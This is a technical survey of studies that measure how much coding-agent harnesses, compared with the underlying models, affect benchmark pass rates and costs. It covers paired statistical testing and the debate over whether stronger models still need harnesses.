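Tests can check most programming work, so a harness's effect should be easier to measure there than in web research, but published estimates vary widely. Some studies find that the harness matters as much as the model, while others find that swapping harnesses changes the results no more than rerunning the same one. Much of this variation comes from which harnesses are compared. The differences are large when one harness suits the model or the task badly, and mostly small among the agents that programmers use every day.

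### Where harnesses differ

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents along 12 dimensions. It finds that the agents combine the same basic loops in different ways and don't fall into distinct types. The differences that show up most in experiments are in tools, editing format, context rules and stopping rules.

mini-SWE-agent has only its command shell, while Claude Code and OpenCode, a popular open-source agent, also have separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, put the instructions and tool descriptions that go out with every call at 16,600 tokens for Claude Code, 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

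A model may also call tools that the harness doesn't have. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) inspected 261 runs of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, in an open-source agent called Goose. The model made 69 calls to tools Goose doesn't offer, nearly all to a file-reading tool. Other models read the files through Goose's shell instead.

The editing format can determine whether a model's correct fix passes. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) connected OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant, to a bug-fixing benchmark in two ways, both with GLM 5.1 as the model. In the first, the model wrote its patch as text. One wrong line number makes such a patch unusable, and the benchmark could not apply 69% of them. In the second, the model edited the files and the benchmark generated the patch from the changes. The pass rate was 19.3% with the first method and 71.2% with the second.

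How a harness manages context matters in long runs. mini-SWE-agent keeps the whole history and stops when the window is full, while Claude Code and OpenCode compact it. Compaction can also go wrong. Yao and colleagues inspected 237 runs with a DeepSeek model, and in 38 of them the agent Nanobot replaced tool results with a compaction notice before the model had received them. In one of those runs, the model kept rereading small pieces of code and did not try to write the solution until request 46.

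Stopping rules include limits on steps, time and the length of one reply. When Qwen3.8-27B reached the reply limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode ended the run. Liu and Han found that 34 of OpenCode's runs on 445 tasks ended this way, and 33 of those runs failed. Harnesses also fail in different ways when the model is stuck. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) classified the failures of three agents. OpenHands handed in a plausible but wrong solution in 14 of 100 runs, while Goose and OpenCode never did.

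### Large gaps on leaderboards

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard records the accuracy and cost of models in different harnesses, on benchmarks that range from bug fixing to web browsing. Most benchmarks have a specialist harness and a general-purpose one. Gundlach and colleagues used these records to test whether models or harnesses explain more of the variation in scores. The benchmark and the amount spent together explained about half of the variation. Adding the harness to the prediction improved it more than adding the model did.

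Costs also differed widely between harnesses. On CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, switching harness sometimes gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to two years of progress, because the price of a given level of performance has been falling about tenfold a year.

This is not a good measure of what a specialised harness adds over Claude Code or Codex. The general-purpose harness on the leaderboard makes the model take every action by writing Python code, and it does badly on some tasks. GPT-5 fixed 12% of the bugs in a small version of SWE-bench Verified with that harness, and 46% with SWE-agent, which was built for that kind of task. Also, the harness that did exceptionally well on CORE-Bench, though counted as specialised, was Claude Code with Claude models.

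The regression may also overstate how much harnesses matter. Most harnesses in the data appear on only one benchmark, so the harness term can fit each benchmark separately, while each model gets a single effect for all benchmarks. The regression therefore understates the importance of a model that is good at coding and poor at browsing. Gundlach and colleagues add that specialist harnesses may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

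*How good is your harness?*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, also tries to separate the effects of harness and model statistically. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, picking the best harness improved results about as much as picking the best model, and some harnesses worked better with some models than with others. The comparison depends on which harnesses and models are included. Adding one very poor harness makes the best one look more valuable, even though nobody would have used the poor one.

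Zhang and colleagues collected published cases in which the model stayed the same and the harness changed. The table shows five of them, plus one from the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard that *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports:

| Model | Benchmark | Lower-scoring harness | Higher-scoring harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | Leaderboard's general-purpose harness, 12% | SWE-agent, 46% |
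| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | Leaderboard's general-purpose harness, 34% | SWE-agent, 68% |
| GPT-5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | mini-SWE-agent, 33.9% | Codex, 49.6% |
| Grok 4 | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-agent, 58.6% | xAI's own harness, 72–75% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | SEAL, a standard harness, 45.9% | Claude Code, 55.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench 2 | Starting harness, 69.7% | Automatically improved harness, 77.0% |

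SWE-agent does better than the other harness in two of these rows and worse in another. In three rows the native harness does better, and a user of that model would probably have chosen it anyway. Only the last row is about improving a harness that already worked well.

Zhang and colleagues argue from such cases that, for long tasks and models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model. On SWE-bench Pro, the top six models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the same harness, while changing the harness moved Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points. But the gap between models is small partly because the comparison includes only the top six. Liu and Han cite a benchmark with the opposite result, *Agents' Last Exam*, where scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness.

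The rise from 69.7% to 77.0% is the most quoted of these results, but it did poorly in a retest. It came from a search that rewrites the harness based on earlier runs. When Wang and colleagues used this method with GPT-5.4 and access to the tests, the share of tasks solved rose from 75.9% to 78.6%, a gain of 2.7 points instead of 7.3. Making five independent attempts and using the tests to pick the best one solved 87.1%. Without the tests, the search made the harness worse, lowering the share solved from 75.3% to 69.7%.

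Unlike the original test, Wang and colleagues' retest used a newer version of the benchmark, with 28 of its 89 tasks repaired, and switched off the part of the search that looks up other people's harnesses. Even so, the 2.7 points come from the same tasks that guided the search, and the average gain on held-out tasks was zero.

### Many harnesses on the same tasks

Zheng and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They gave seven harnesses the same 350 bug reports in eight languages, with the same task prompt and time limit, and ran every combination with three models three times. These are the average pass rates for six of the harnesses:

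| Harness | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1% | 62.8% | 81.7% |
| OpenClaw | 71.2% | 60.9% | 79.8% |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7% | 58.3% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1% | 56.8% | 76.5% |
| nanobot | 68.7% | 52.5% | 79.6% |
| GenericAgent | 62.9% | 38.5% | 71.5% |

The seventh is a version of GenericAgent that Meta-Harness, the search system described earlier, improved using these same 350 tasks. It scored 2.8 to 6.6 points higher than the original, but Zheng and colleagues point out that the comparison is unfair to the others.

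The largest gap is 24.3 points, between Hermes Agent and GenericAgent with the Qwen model. (The first version of the paper reported 27.4, which later work often quotes.) GenericAgent accounts for most of the spread. Without it, the gaps between the best and worst harness shrink to 4.4, 10.3 and 5.6 points. It is also the cheapest harness. With DeepSeek it cost $12 for all 350 tasks, while the other five cost $36 to $99. The 24-point gap therefore partly reflects differences in spending.

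Hermes Agent came first with all three models, beating OpenClaw by 1.9 points each time. The lead is small but probably real, given how consistent it is. With DeepSeek, Hermes was also cheaper than OpenClaw ($36 against $50).

Yao and colleagues ran a broader comparison with fewer repeats. Their benchmark has 274 general tasks, such as cleaning sales data or repairing a repository, and 26 that involve images or other media. A program scores the finished files and gives partial credit. Seven harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Goose, ran the general tasks with ten models, once each.

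For nine of the ten models, the average score on the general tasks differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points between the best and worst harness. For Qwen3.8-27B the gap was 39.2 points, because it scored 25.9 in Goose and 34.3 in Nanobot but between 58 and 65 in the other five. No harness was best for every model. Gaps were larger when only tasks with full marks counted. With GLM-5.3, for example, OpenCode got full marks on 35.8% of the tasks and Codex on 22.3%.

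The 13.5-point gap between the best and worst harness overstates what a user can gain from careful selection, because nobody knows beforehand which harness will perform best. A much better estimate comes from Yao and colleagues, who chose a harness for each model on some of the tasks and scored it on others. Compared with using one shared harness for all models, this raised the share of fully completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 points and changed the average score by less than 0.2 points.

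### Small gaps between everyday coding agents

Liu and Han, of Shandong University, compared the harnesses Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent as their developers ship them. Unlike most studies, they also reran the same model in the same harness and used the change between runs to judge the differences between harnesses.

They split 492 tasks from SWE-bench Verified into the 45 hardest, which take a skilled person more than an hour, and 447 others, of which they could score 445. Seven models ran the hard tasks and four ran the larger set. These are the pass rates on the larger set, with repeat runs shown separately:

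| Harness | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.7% | 78.2% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 95.1% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 71.5%, 70.3% | 79.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 93.1% |
| OpenCode | 66.6% | 70.1% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 93.4% |

Claude Code sends about twenty times as much fixed text with each call as mini-SWE-agent, but the two harnesses' averages over the four models were 0.2 points apart. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.9 to +1.2, so a large average difference is very unlikely. For a single model, the data rule out gaps of more than 5 points between these two harnesses. On the 45 hard tasks, each of the three harnesses scored highest with some models, and their averages over all seven models were within 1.5 points of each other.

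Two exceptions stand out. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the others on the larger set, apparently in part because it cut off some replies. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the hard tasks in both of its runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. On the larger set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart with that model. Results from one model or set of tasks may therefore be a poor guide to results from another.

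The study's first version tested five models and reached much the same conclusion. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, reports that pass rates for Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were equivalent within a margin of five points, while cost per task differed by up to threefold. He also describes *HarnessTax*, a study from Berkeley and the evaluation company Arena, which ran seven models in Claude Code, Codex and a minimal harness called Pi, three times on each of 60 tasks. Pass rates again differed by only a few points between harnesses.

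Costs varied much more, but larger harnesses did not always cost more. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode 36, a difference that could easily be chance. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three despite its tiny prompt, because the model took 141 steps in it and 104 in Claude Code. With Claude Opus 5.5, all three costs were within 10% of each other. Liu and Han also cite a study of 35 successive releases of one harness, which found that token use almost doubled with no significant gain in score.

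In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) tested whether a model does better in its developer's own harness. The tasks came from four private code repositories and from programming contests held after the models' training data ended, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers. Opus 4.8 ran 80 tasks twice in Anthropic's toolkit and twice in deepagents, an open harness that works with any vendor's model. GPT-5.5 did the same in OpenAI's toolkit and deepagents.

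| Model | Native harness | deepagents | Native minus deepagents, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all 80 tasks | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| GPT-5.5, all 80 tasks | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |
| Opus 4.8, 61 repository tasks | 37.7% | 46.7% | −9.0 | −17.2 to −0.8 |
| Opus 4.8, 19 contest tasks | 84.2% | 60.5% | +23.7 | +2.6 to +44.7 |

The small average for Opus 4.8 combines two opposite effects, and the split between them is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003). However, Arjmandi noticed the pattern after seeing the data, and the study included only 19 contest tasks. The study found no native advantage, but it doesn't show that the harnesses are equal, because the intervals for the overall gaps are wide enough to allow a difference of several points either way.

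The stopping rule also affects the comparison. Arjmandi cancelled each run after 20 minutes and graded whatever patch existed. With Opus 4.8, 32 of the 160 deepagents runs hit this limit, and 11 of them had already produced a working patch. Only one native run hit it. If cancelled runs counted as failures, deepagents would drop from 50% to about 43%, and the native harness would lead by almost six points.

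Liu and Han found little sign of a native advantage either. On the 45 hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs of Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code was about 2 points ahead of the other two, but the difference was not significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek's own harness came fourth of six with the DeepSeek model. This counts against Gundlach and colleagues' speculation that training a model inside its own harness gives it an advantage that outsiders can't match. One case does point that way. *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of writing game code, reports that Claude Code had the highest solve rate for every model tested, including models from other developers.

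### A fortyfold difference in tokens

Vats and Golev tested Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 command-line tasks with two models. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose passed 48% of the tasks and the other two passed 50% each. With MiniMax M2.5, Goose passed 38% and the other two 46% each. Only the 8-point gap with MiniMax M2.5 is at the edge of significance, with a 95% interval from −18 to 0. They ran each combination of harness and model once.

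Vats and Golev report that, with the Qwen model, OpenCode used 1.15 million tokens per solved task and Goose used 28,000, a ratio of about 40. The Goose figure is hard to believe. Goose solved 24 of the 50 tasks, so it would have used about 675,000 tokens in total. It averaged 18 turns per task, or 900 turns overall, which leaves 750 tokens per turn. A harness that resends its instructions and history at every step needs more than that. Goose's own total, which Vats and Golev relied on, probably leaves out most of the repeated text.

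Yao and colleagues counted the tokens of every request and found 249,000 per task for Goose and 331,000 for OpenCode. The tasks and models were different, but a ratio of 1.3 is more plausible than 40. In Vats and Golev's test, Goose and OpenHands also had to stop after 40 turns, while OpenCode had only a 15-minute time limit.

Arjmandi made and documented a similar error. Some toolkits include cached text in their count of input tokens and others leave it out. The study's software added cached text to every count that listed it separately, including the deepagents count, which already included it. In the first version of the paper, deepagents cost 2.6 times as much per solved task as the native harness with Opus 4.8. The corrected figure is 1.3 to 1.6 times, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3 because 58 runs on the Anthropic account ended without a record of their usage.

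### Why the gaps differ so much

The gap between two harnesses depends most on the quality of the weaker one. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two research harnesses, ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. Devstral-2, an open coding model, solved 63.5% of the tasks on average in a minimal harness called nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, which has more features. Every nano-agent run scored far above every R2E-Gym run, so the gap of almost 29 points is certainly real. R2E-Gym isn't a bad harness for every model, since DeepSWE-preview, which was trained inside it, did slightly better there than in nano-agent, by 34.4% to 31.4%.

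Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode have many users who complain when something breaks, and their developers test them with many models. This helps explain why the gaps between them are smaller than those between research harnesses or between assistants adapted for coding. A team can gain a lot by replacing a harness that fails in an obvious way, such as by producing patches that don't apply, but it should expect to gain much less if it already uses a good default harness.

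On leaderboards, the people who submit entries choose which model to pair with which harness. A company may tune a harness to one model for weeks and submit only its best result, while another model gets the standard set-up. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the harness from the effects of effort, budget and date. A paired design, in which the same models do the same tasks in each harness, removes much of this problem. Liu and Han's study and Zheng and colleagues' study both use paired designs, but their results still differ, mainly because the studies include different harnesses.

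Budgets are the third source of disagreement. GenericAgent spent a fraction of what its rivals did, and Arjmandi's result depends on how one counts timeouts. In Yao and colleagues' study, Nanobot averaged 38 requests per task with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 9 to 15 for the other harnesses, and cost about three times as much as OpenClaw. It still completed fewer tasks in full (24.8% against 31.0%). Spending more doesn't reliably help, but a harness that gets less time or fewer steps is at a disadvantage unrelated to its design.

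The effect of a harness also depends on the model. Small models have trouble with awkward interfaces. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of command-line tasks, Qwen3.5-9B scored 43.1 in a harness written for small models and 25.0 in OpenHands. Lewis's managed context, described earlier, helped a great deal when the context window was small but made no difference when it was large.

### Telling a harness effect from a rerun

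Repeated runs of the same set-up solve slightly different sets of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each set-up ten times on 500 tasks, and the best and worst runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, depending on the model and harness. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's choices, to zero did not help. Hardware rounding and the way servers group requests still cause tiny differences, and the runs split within the first few percent of the text. After that, the model may follow a different plan.

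Liu and Han counted how many tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun changed a median of 13% of outcomes, as did a change of harness, while a change of model changed 26%. They also checked whether each harness did consistently better on particular tasks. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which exactly one of two harnesses passed a task in each of two runs. The same harness passed both times in 5 cases, and the passing harness switched in 7, about what chance would give.

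Low overlap between the tasks a model solves in different harnesses may reflect variation between runs rather than a harness effect. *Pairing Matters* (2026) reports that GLM-4.7-F solved 62 tasks in at least one of six harnesses but only 15 in all six. The ratio is similar in Bjarnason and colleagues' data, where DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five, with nothing changed between attempts. In *Pairing Matters*, however, Qwen3-Coder solved 79 tasks in at least one harness and only 5 in all six, a much larger gap than reruns would be likely to produce.

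Comparing two harnesses on the same tasks calls for a paired test. Suppose harnesses A and B each try the same 100 tasks. Both harnesses solve 44 of them, neither solves 36, A alone solves 14 and B alone solves 6. A passes 58% and B passes 50%, so A is 8 points ahead.

The 80 tasks where they agree say nothing about which is better. If the harnesses were equally good, each of the other 20 would be as likely to go to A as to B, like 20 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction, is

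p = 2 × [C(20,14) + C(20,15) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = 2 × 60,460 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.12,

where C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 20. Statisticians call this McNemar's exact test. Two equally good harnesses would differ by this much about one time in eight, so the result is weak evidence for A. An approximate 95% interval for the gap runs from −1 to +17 points. With a split of 15 to 5, p would be 0.04. With 300 tasks and the same proportions (42 to 18), it would be about 0.003.

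A test that ignored the pairing and compared 58 out of 100 with 50 out of 100 would give p = 0.26. Studies should publish their results task by task, because a reader can't tell from the two pass rates alone whether the harnesses' results differed on 8 tasks or on 80.

The test doesn't protect against running many comparisons and reporting the one that stands out. In Liu and Han's first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, and the difference was significant (p = 0.024) even after correcting for three comparisons, so that run alone would have suggested a harness effect. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

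Chance produces larger gaps when a comparison picks out the best and worst of many harnesses. Suppose seven harnesses were identical and any two runs disagreed on 13% of 274 tasks, or about 36 tasks. The gap between two harnesses would have a standard deviation of √36 = 6 tasks, or 2.2 points, and the best of the seven would beat the worst by about 4 points on average. The 13.5-point gap that Yao and colleagues found in fully completed tasks is much too big for chance alone to explain. The smallest of their gaps in average score, 5.0 points, is not far above 4 points, although partial credit makes the two figures hard to compare directly.

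Small gains need a lot of runs. If σ is the standard deviation of the score between identical runs and δ is the true gain, each harness needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

runs to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level. With σ = 1.5 points, this gives 9 runs for a gain of 2 points and about 36 for a gain of 1 point. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) quotes the same numbers from Bjarnason and colleagues' own analysis. They apply to SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks, and a smaller benchmark needs more.

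Many published gains are in this range. Lee and colleagues report that their automatically designed harness beat the next-best agent for Claude Haiku 4.5 by 2.1 points on 89 tasks, which is about two tasks. Zhipu AI advertises a gain of 2.4 points over Claude Code for its own harness. Either gain could be real, but two runs of the same harness would often differ by that much. Liu and Han calculate that one run on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. One run on 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference four times in five.

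Repeating runs reduces only the random variation between them. Finding out whether a harness will help on other code also takes more tasks, because a hundred runs on the same 45 bugs would still measure performance only on those bugs.

### What a report has to disclose

Zhang and colleagues argue that a leaderboard should either run every model in the same named harness or vary both models and harnesses and publish the whole grid. A fixed harness takes fewer runs and allows a fair ranking, but only for that harness, which may suit some models better than others. Gundlach and colleagues suggest choosing by purpose. A leaderboard meant to predict how a model will do in use should run it in the harness people will use. One meant to find the most a model can do should try several harnesses, keep the best result, and publish how many it tried, since the best of ten scores tends to be higher than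 the best of two.

For a claim that one harness beats another, a reader needs to know:

- **The exact set-up.** This means the versions of the model and the harness, the reasoning setting and any changes from the defaults. Popular harnesses ship more than two releases a day, according to Liu and Han.
- **How the harness connects to the benchmark.** In Zheng and colleagues' test, this alone moved OpenClaw from 19.3% to 71.2%.
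- **The limits on steps, time and reply length, and how the study scored runs that hit them.**
- **What the agent could look up.** When Liu and Han allowed web access in early runs, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts fetched the official fix from GitHub, and they threw those runs away. Zheng and colleagues found the fixes in the history of some repositories. After they removed them, Opus 4.7's pass rate on the affected tasks fell by 8 points.
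- **Which tasks the developers used to tune the harness, and how they chose the tasks for the final score.** Arjmandi's 80 tasks, for example, include every one on which the two native set-ups had disagreed in an earlier run. That makes up 30% of them, against 9% of the full set.
- **The number of runs, with at least one rerun of the baseline.**
- **The result of every task in every run**, so that others can do the paired test.
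- **The cost**, with cached input, new input and output counted separately, one price list for all harnesses, and the number of runs that have no usage record. Failed runs belong in the total, because the user pays for them too.

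## Whether stronger models still need the harness

Most of the experiments so far hold the model fixed and change the harness. But developers release stronger models every few months, so a harness that is worth using today could be useless with the next model. Opinions on this fall roughly into two camps.

One camp expects models to take over the harness's work. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) argues that models keep absorbing parts of the harness into their weights and that engineers then delete those parts. Some in this camp go further and say that rules written for older models now hold newer ones back. The other camp holds that an outer loop adds computation that a model of the same size can't do in one pass, so training alone cannot replace it.

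The two camps are partly talking about different things. The first mostly objects to fixed workflows, such as an instruction to plan before coding or a rule that compacts the history at 90% of the context window. The second defends repeated calls with memory kept outside the model, and a harness can have both of those without a fixed workflow.

### A harness that decides very little

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Freehand*, made the strongest recent case for the first position. They describe it as the Bitter Lesson applied to harnesses. The Bitter Lesson is the idea that knowledge people build into AI systems helps at first, but general methods eventually outgrow it. Their harness, from Microsoft Research and several Chinese universities, has four parts:

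- a prompt of about 200 words that describes the environment and prescribes no workflow
- one tool, a command shell, where the model sets the time limit for each command
- a history that the model edits itself, instead of automatic compaction
- a meter that shows the context size, tokens, cost and elapsed time after every turn

Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft's Freehand Beats Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI*, reports roughly 350 tokens of fixed text for Freehand, 8,500 for Claude Code and 15,100 for Codex. Liu and Han counted 16,600 for Claude Code, so these figures probably depend on the version and settings.

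The main test used GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon on five benchmarks, covering 11 of the 15 possible pairs of model and benchmark. Zeng and colleagues report that Freehand scored higher than the model's native harness in all 11, by 5.1 points on average and at 49% lower cost. The widest margin was on OSWorld 2.1, which tests how well a model operates a desktop computer. According to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra scored 76.2% there in Freehand at $3.96 per task, and 68.3% in Codex at $14.94.

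Eleven wins out of 11 would happen by chance about once in 2,000 times if the harnesses were equally good and the settings were independent. But the settings share three models and five benchmarks, so they aren't independent. Zeng and colleagues also designed the harness they were testing. Codex was built mainly for programming, which may explain some of the gap on desktop tasks.

Freehand also beat another bash-only harness, which fixed the workflow and the time limits. So the benefit doesn't come only from having fewer tools. It could come from letting the model choose its own workflow and time limits, or from the editable history and the meter.

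With lower-tier models, the result reversed and the native harnesses beat Freehand. In *FreeHand Agent Harness Explained*, an AI-assisted summary of other people's reports, alokrm (2026) puts the gap at 5 to 7 points. Zeng and colleagues attribute the reversal to preset rules, which they say help weaker models but restrict the strongest.

A small outside test reproduced the savings but not the reversal. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *The harness that decides least wins*, wrote two harnesses of their own. One required the model to explore, plan, implement and verify, and stopped any command after 20 seconds. The other followed Freehand's design. Two Claude models each did eight tasks twice in each harness, for 64 runs in all:

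| Model | Harness | Passed | Cost of 16 runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Prescriptive | 14 of 16 | $0.190 | 15.4 s |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Minimal | 16 of 16 | $0.141 | 10.6 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Prescriptive | 15 of 16 | $0.774 | 22.2 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Minimal | 16 of 16 | $0.584 | 14.3 s |

All three failures came from one task, a software build that takes 35 seconds, which Alfred and Bob included to expose the 20-second limit. Both models spent 8 to 10 turns struggling with the limit. In the minimal harness, they set a longer limit and finished in three turns. Raising the fixed limit would also have solved the problem, so the failures are better evidence against that setting than against prescriptive harnesses in general.

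On the other seven tasks, both harnesses passed every run, and the minimal one was 13 to 17% cheaper and 17 to 22% faster. Because every run passed, these tasks can't show which harness helps the weaker model more. Alfred and Bob also suggest that their tasks were too easy for Haiku to need any support. Their result is therefore not evidence for or against the reversal.

### Models that lose little in a generic harness

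If strong models need less from a harness, they should lose less when someone takes away the one their developer built. Ramp, a financial software company, ran coding agents in their native harnesses and in a generic one with only a shell. In November 2026, micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, compared each model's loss with its score on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. These are the three largest and three smallest losses among 13 models:

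| Model | Ability index | Native harness | Generic harness | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

The two models with the highest index scores in the table either lost almost nothing or gained. Across all 13 models, ability explained about 30% of the variation in the losses (R² = 0.304, p = 0.051). That is suggestive, but most of the variation remains unexplained. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have nearly the same ability score, yet their losses are nine points apart.

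The two strongest models in the table are both from Anthropic, and two of the three models that lost the most are from OpenAI. Perhaps Claude models simply work well in a bare shell. Opus 5.5's gain of 3.4 points is also no larger than the gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs in some of Bjarnason and colleagues' tests.

Training may matter as much as ability. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a paired study of four harnesses and five models, describes Polar, a method that trains a model by reinforcement learning inside existing harnesses. One model gained 0.6 points this way in Qwen Code, its developer's own harness, and 22.6 points in Codex. The gain in Qwen Code was probably small because the model was already adapted to it. If so, a model can adapt to one harness and still do badly in another, and a large loss in Ramp's data may be a sign of narrow training.

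### What Anthropic removed and what it kept

Before-and-after scores don't show which parts of a harness a better model makes unnecessary. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) describes in unusual detail how its author, the engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran, rebuilt a harness for writing whole applications as new Claude models came out.

An earlier version, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, cleared the context between sessions and started a fresh agent with written handover notes, because Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it seemed to be near its context limit, even after compaction. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets and relied on ordinary compaction for long runs.

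The new harness had three agents:

1. A planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification.
2. A generator built the application in "sprints", one feature at a time.
3. An evaluator clicked through the running application like a user, graded each sprint against criteria that it and the generator had agreed beforehand, and sent failed work back with detailed comments.

Rajasekaran asked this harness and a single agent to write a program that makes retro video games. *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, a blog post about the experiment, reports that the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The harness's program had more features and its games were playable, although the player couldn't get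 past a wall in one level.

This comparison covers only one request, and the person who built the harness judged it. The single agent also spent less than a twentieth as much as the harness. For $200, it could have made 22 attempts, and a simple check that the controls worked might have found a playable one.

The useful part is what happened when Anthropic tried to simplify the harness. Rajasekaran first cut it back drastically, couldn't reproduce the original's performance, and could no longer tell which parts had mattered. He then removed one part at a time, by then with Opus 4.6:

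| Part | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Removed with Opus 4.5 | The model no longer wrapped up early |
| Sprints | Removed with Opus 4.6 | The builder worked coherently for over two hours without them |
| Evaluator | Kept, but moved from every sprint to the end of the run | It still found missing features |
| Planner | Kept | Without it, the generator started building at once and produced fewer features |

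The simplified harness built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator gave the generator specific problems to fix. It found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and, in a later round, that the record button didn't capture sound.

Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone. Most of his builds were near that limit for Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.6 could handle many of them reliably, and on those the evaluator only added cost. So a harness part can become useless for one task while still helping with a harder one. He expects better models to change which combinations of harness parts are useful, not to reduce their number. His judgement comes from a handful of unscored builds, but it fits the earlier results on easy problems, where checking had nothing left to correct.

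### What a loop can compute that one pass cannot

The second camp has a mathematical argument from *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026). It concerns the simple problem of deciding whether a map of N junctions joined by one-way streets has a route from junction s to junction t.

Suppose a model can answer only one kind of question, whether a street runs directly from junction u to junction v. This is a lookup in a table of yes-or-no entries. A harness can still use it to solve the whole problem:

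1. The harness keeps a list of junctions it has reached, which at first contains only s.
2. It takes a junction it has reached but not yet explored and asks the model, for each of the N junctions, whether a street leads there.
3. It adds every new junction to the list.
4. If t appears, there is a route. If the harness runs out of unexplored junctions first, there isn't one.

This takes at most N² questions, each no harder for the model than a lookup, and memory proportional to N. For a map with 1,000 junctions, that is at most a million questions.

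A language model that answers the whole question in one pass sends its input through a fixed number of transformer layers. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a fixed-depth transformer can compute only what a type of circuit called TC⁰ can. These circuits can grow wider as the input grows, but not deeper.

The route problem is among the hardest in a class called NL, roughly the problems that a machine with very little memory can solve if it is allowed to guess. Very simple circuits can translate any other problem in NL into a question about routes, so if TC⁰ circuits could always find routes, they could solve everything in NL. Most complexity theorists believe TC⁰ circuits can't do this, though nobody has proved it. If the theorists are right, no fixed-depth transformer of reasonable (polynomial) size can solve every map in one pass.

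A little reasoning before the answer doesn't help. The proof covers models that write up to c·log₂(n+1) tokens, where n is the input length and c is any constant. With 1,000 junctions, the table has a million entries, so the limit is about 20c tokens. There are few enough possible texts of this length that a fixed-depth circuit could check them all in parallel. But the theorem doesn't cover a model whose reasoning grows much faster than this as the map grows. Such a model could write out the search step by step, so a single call could do what the loop does.

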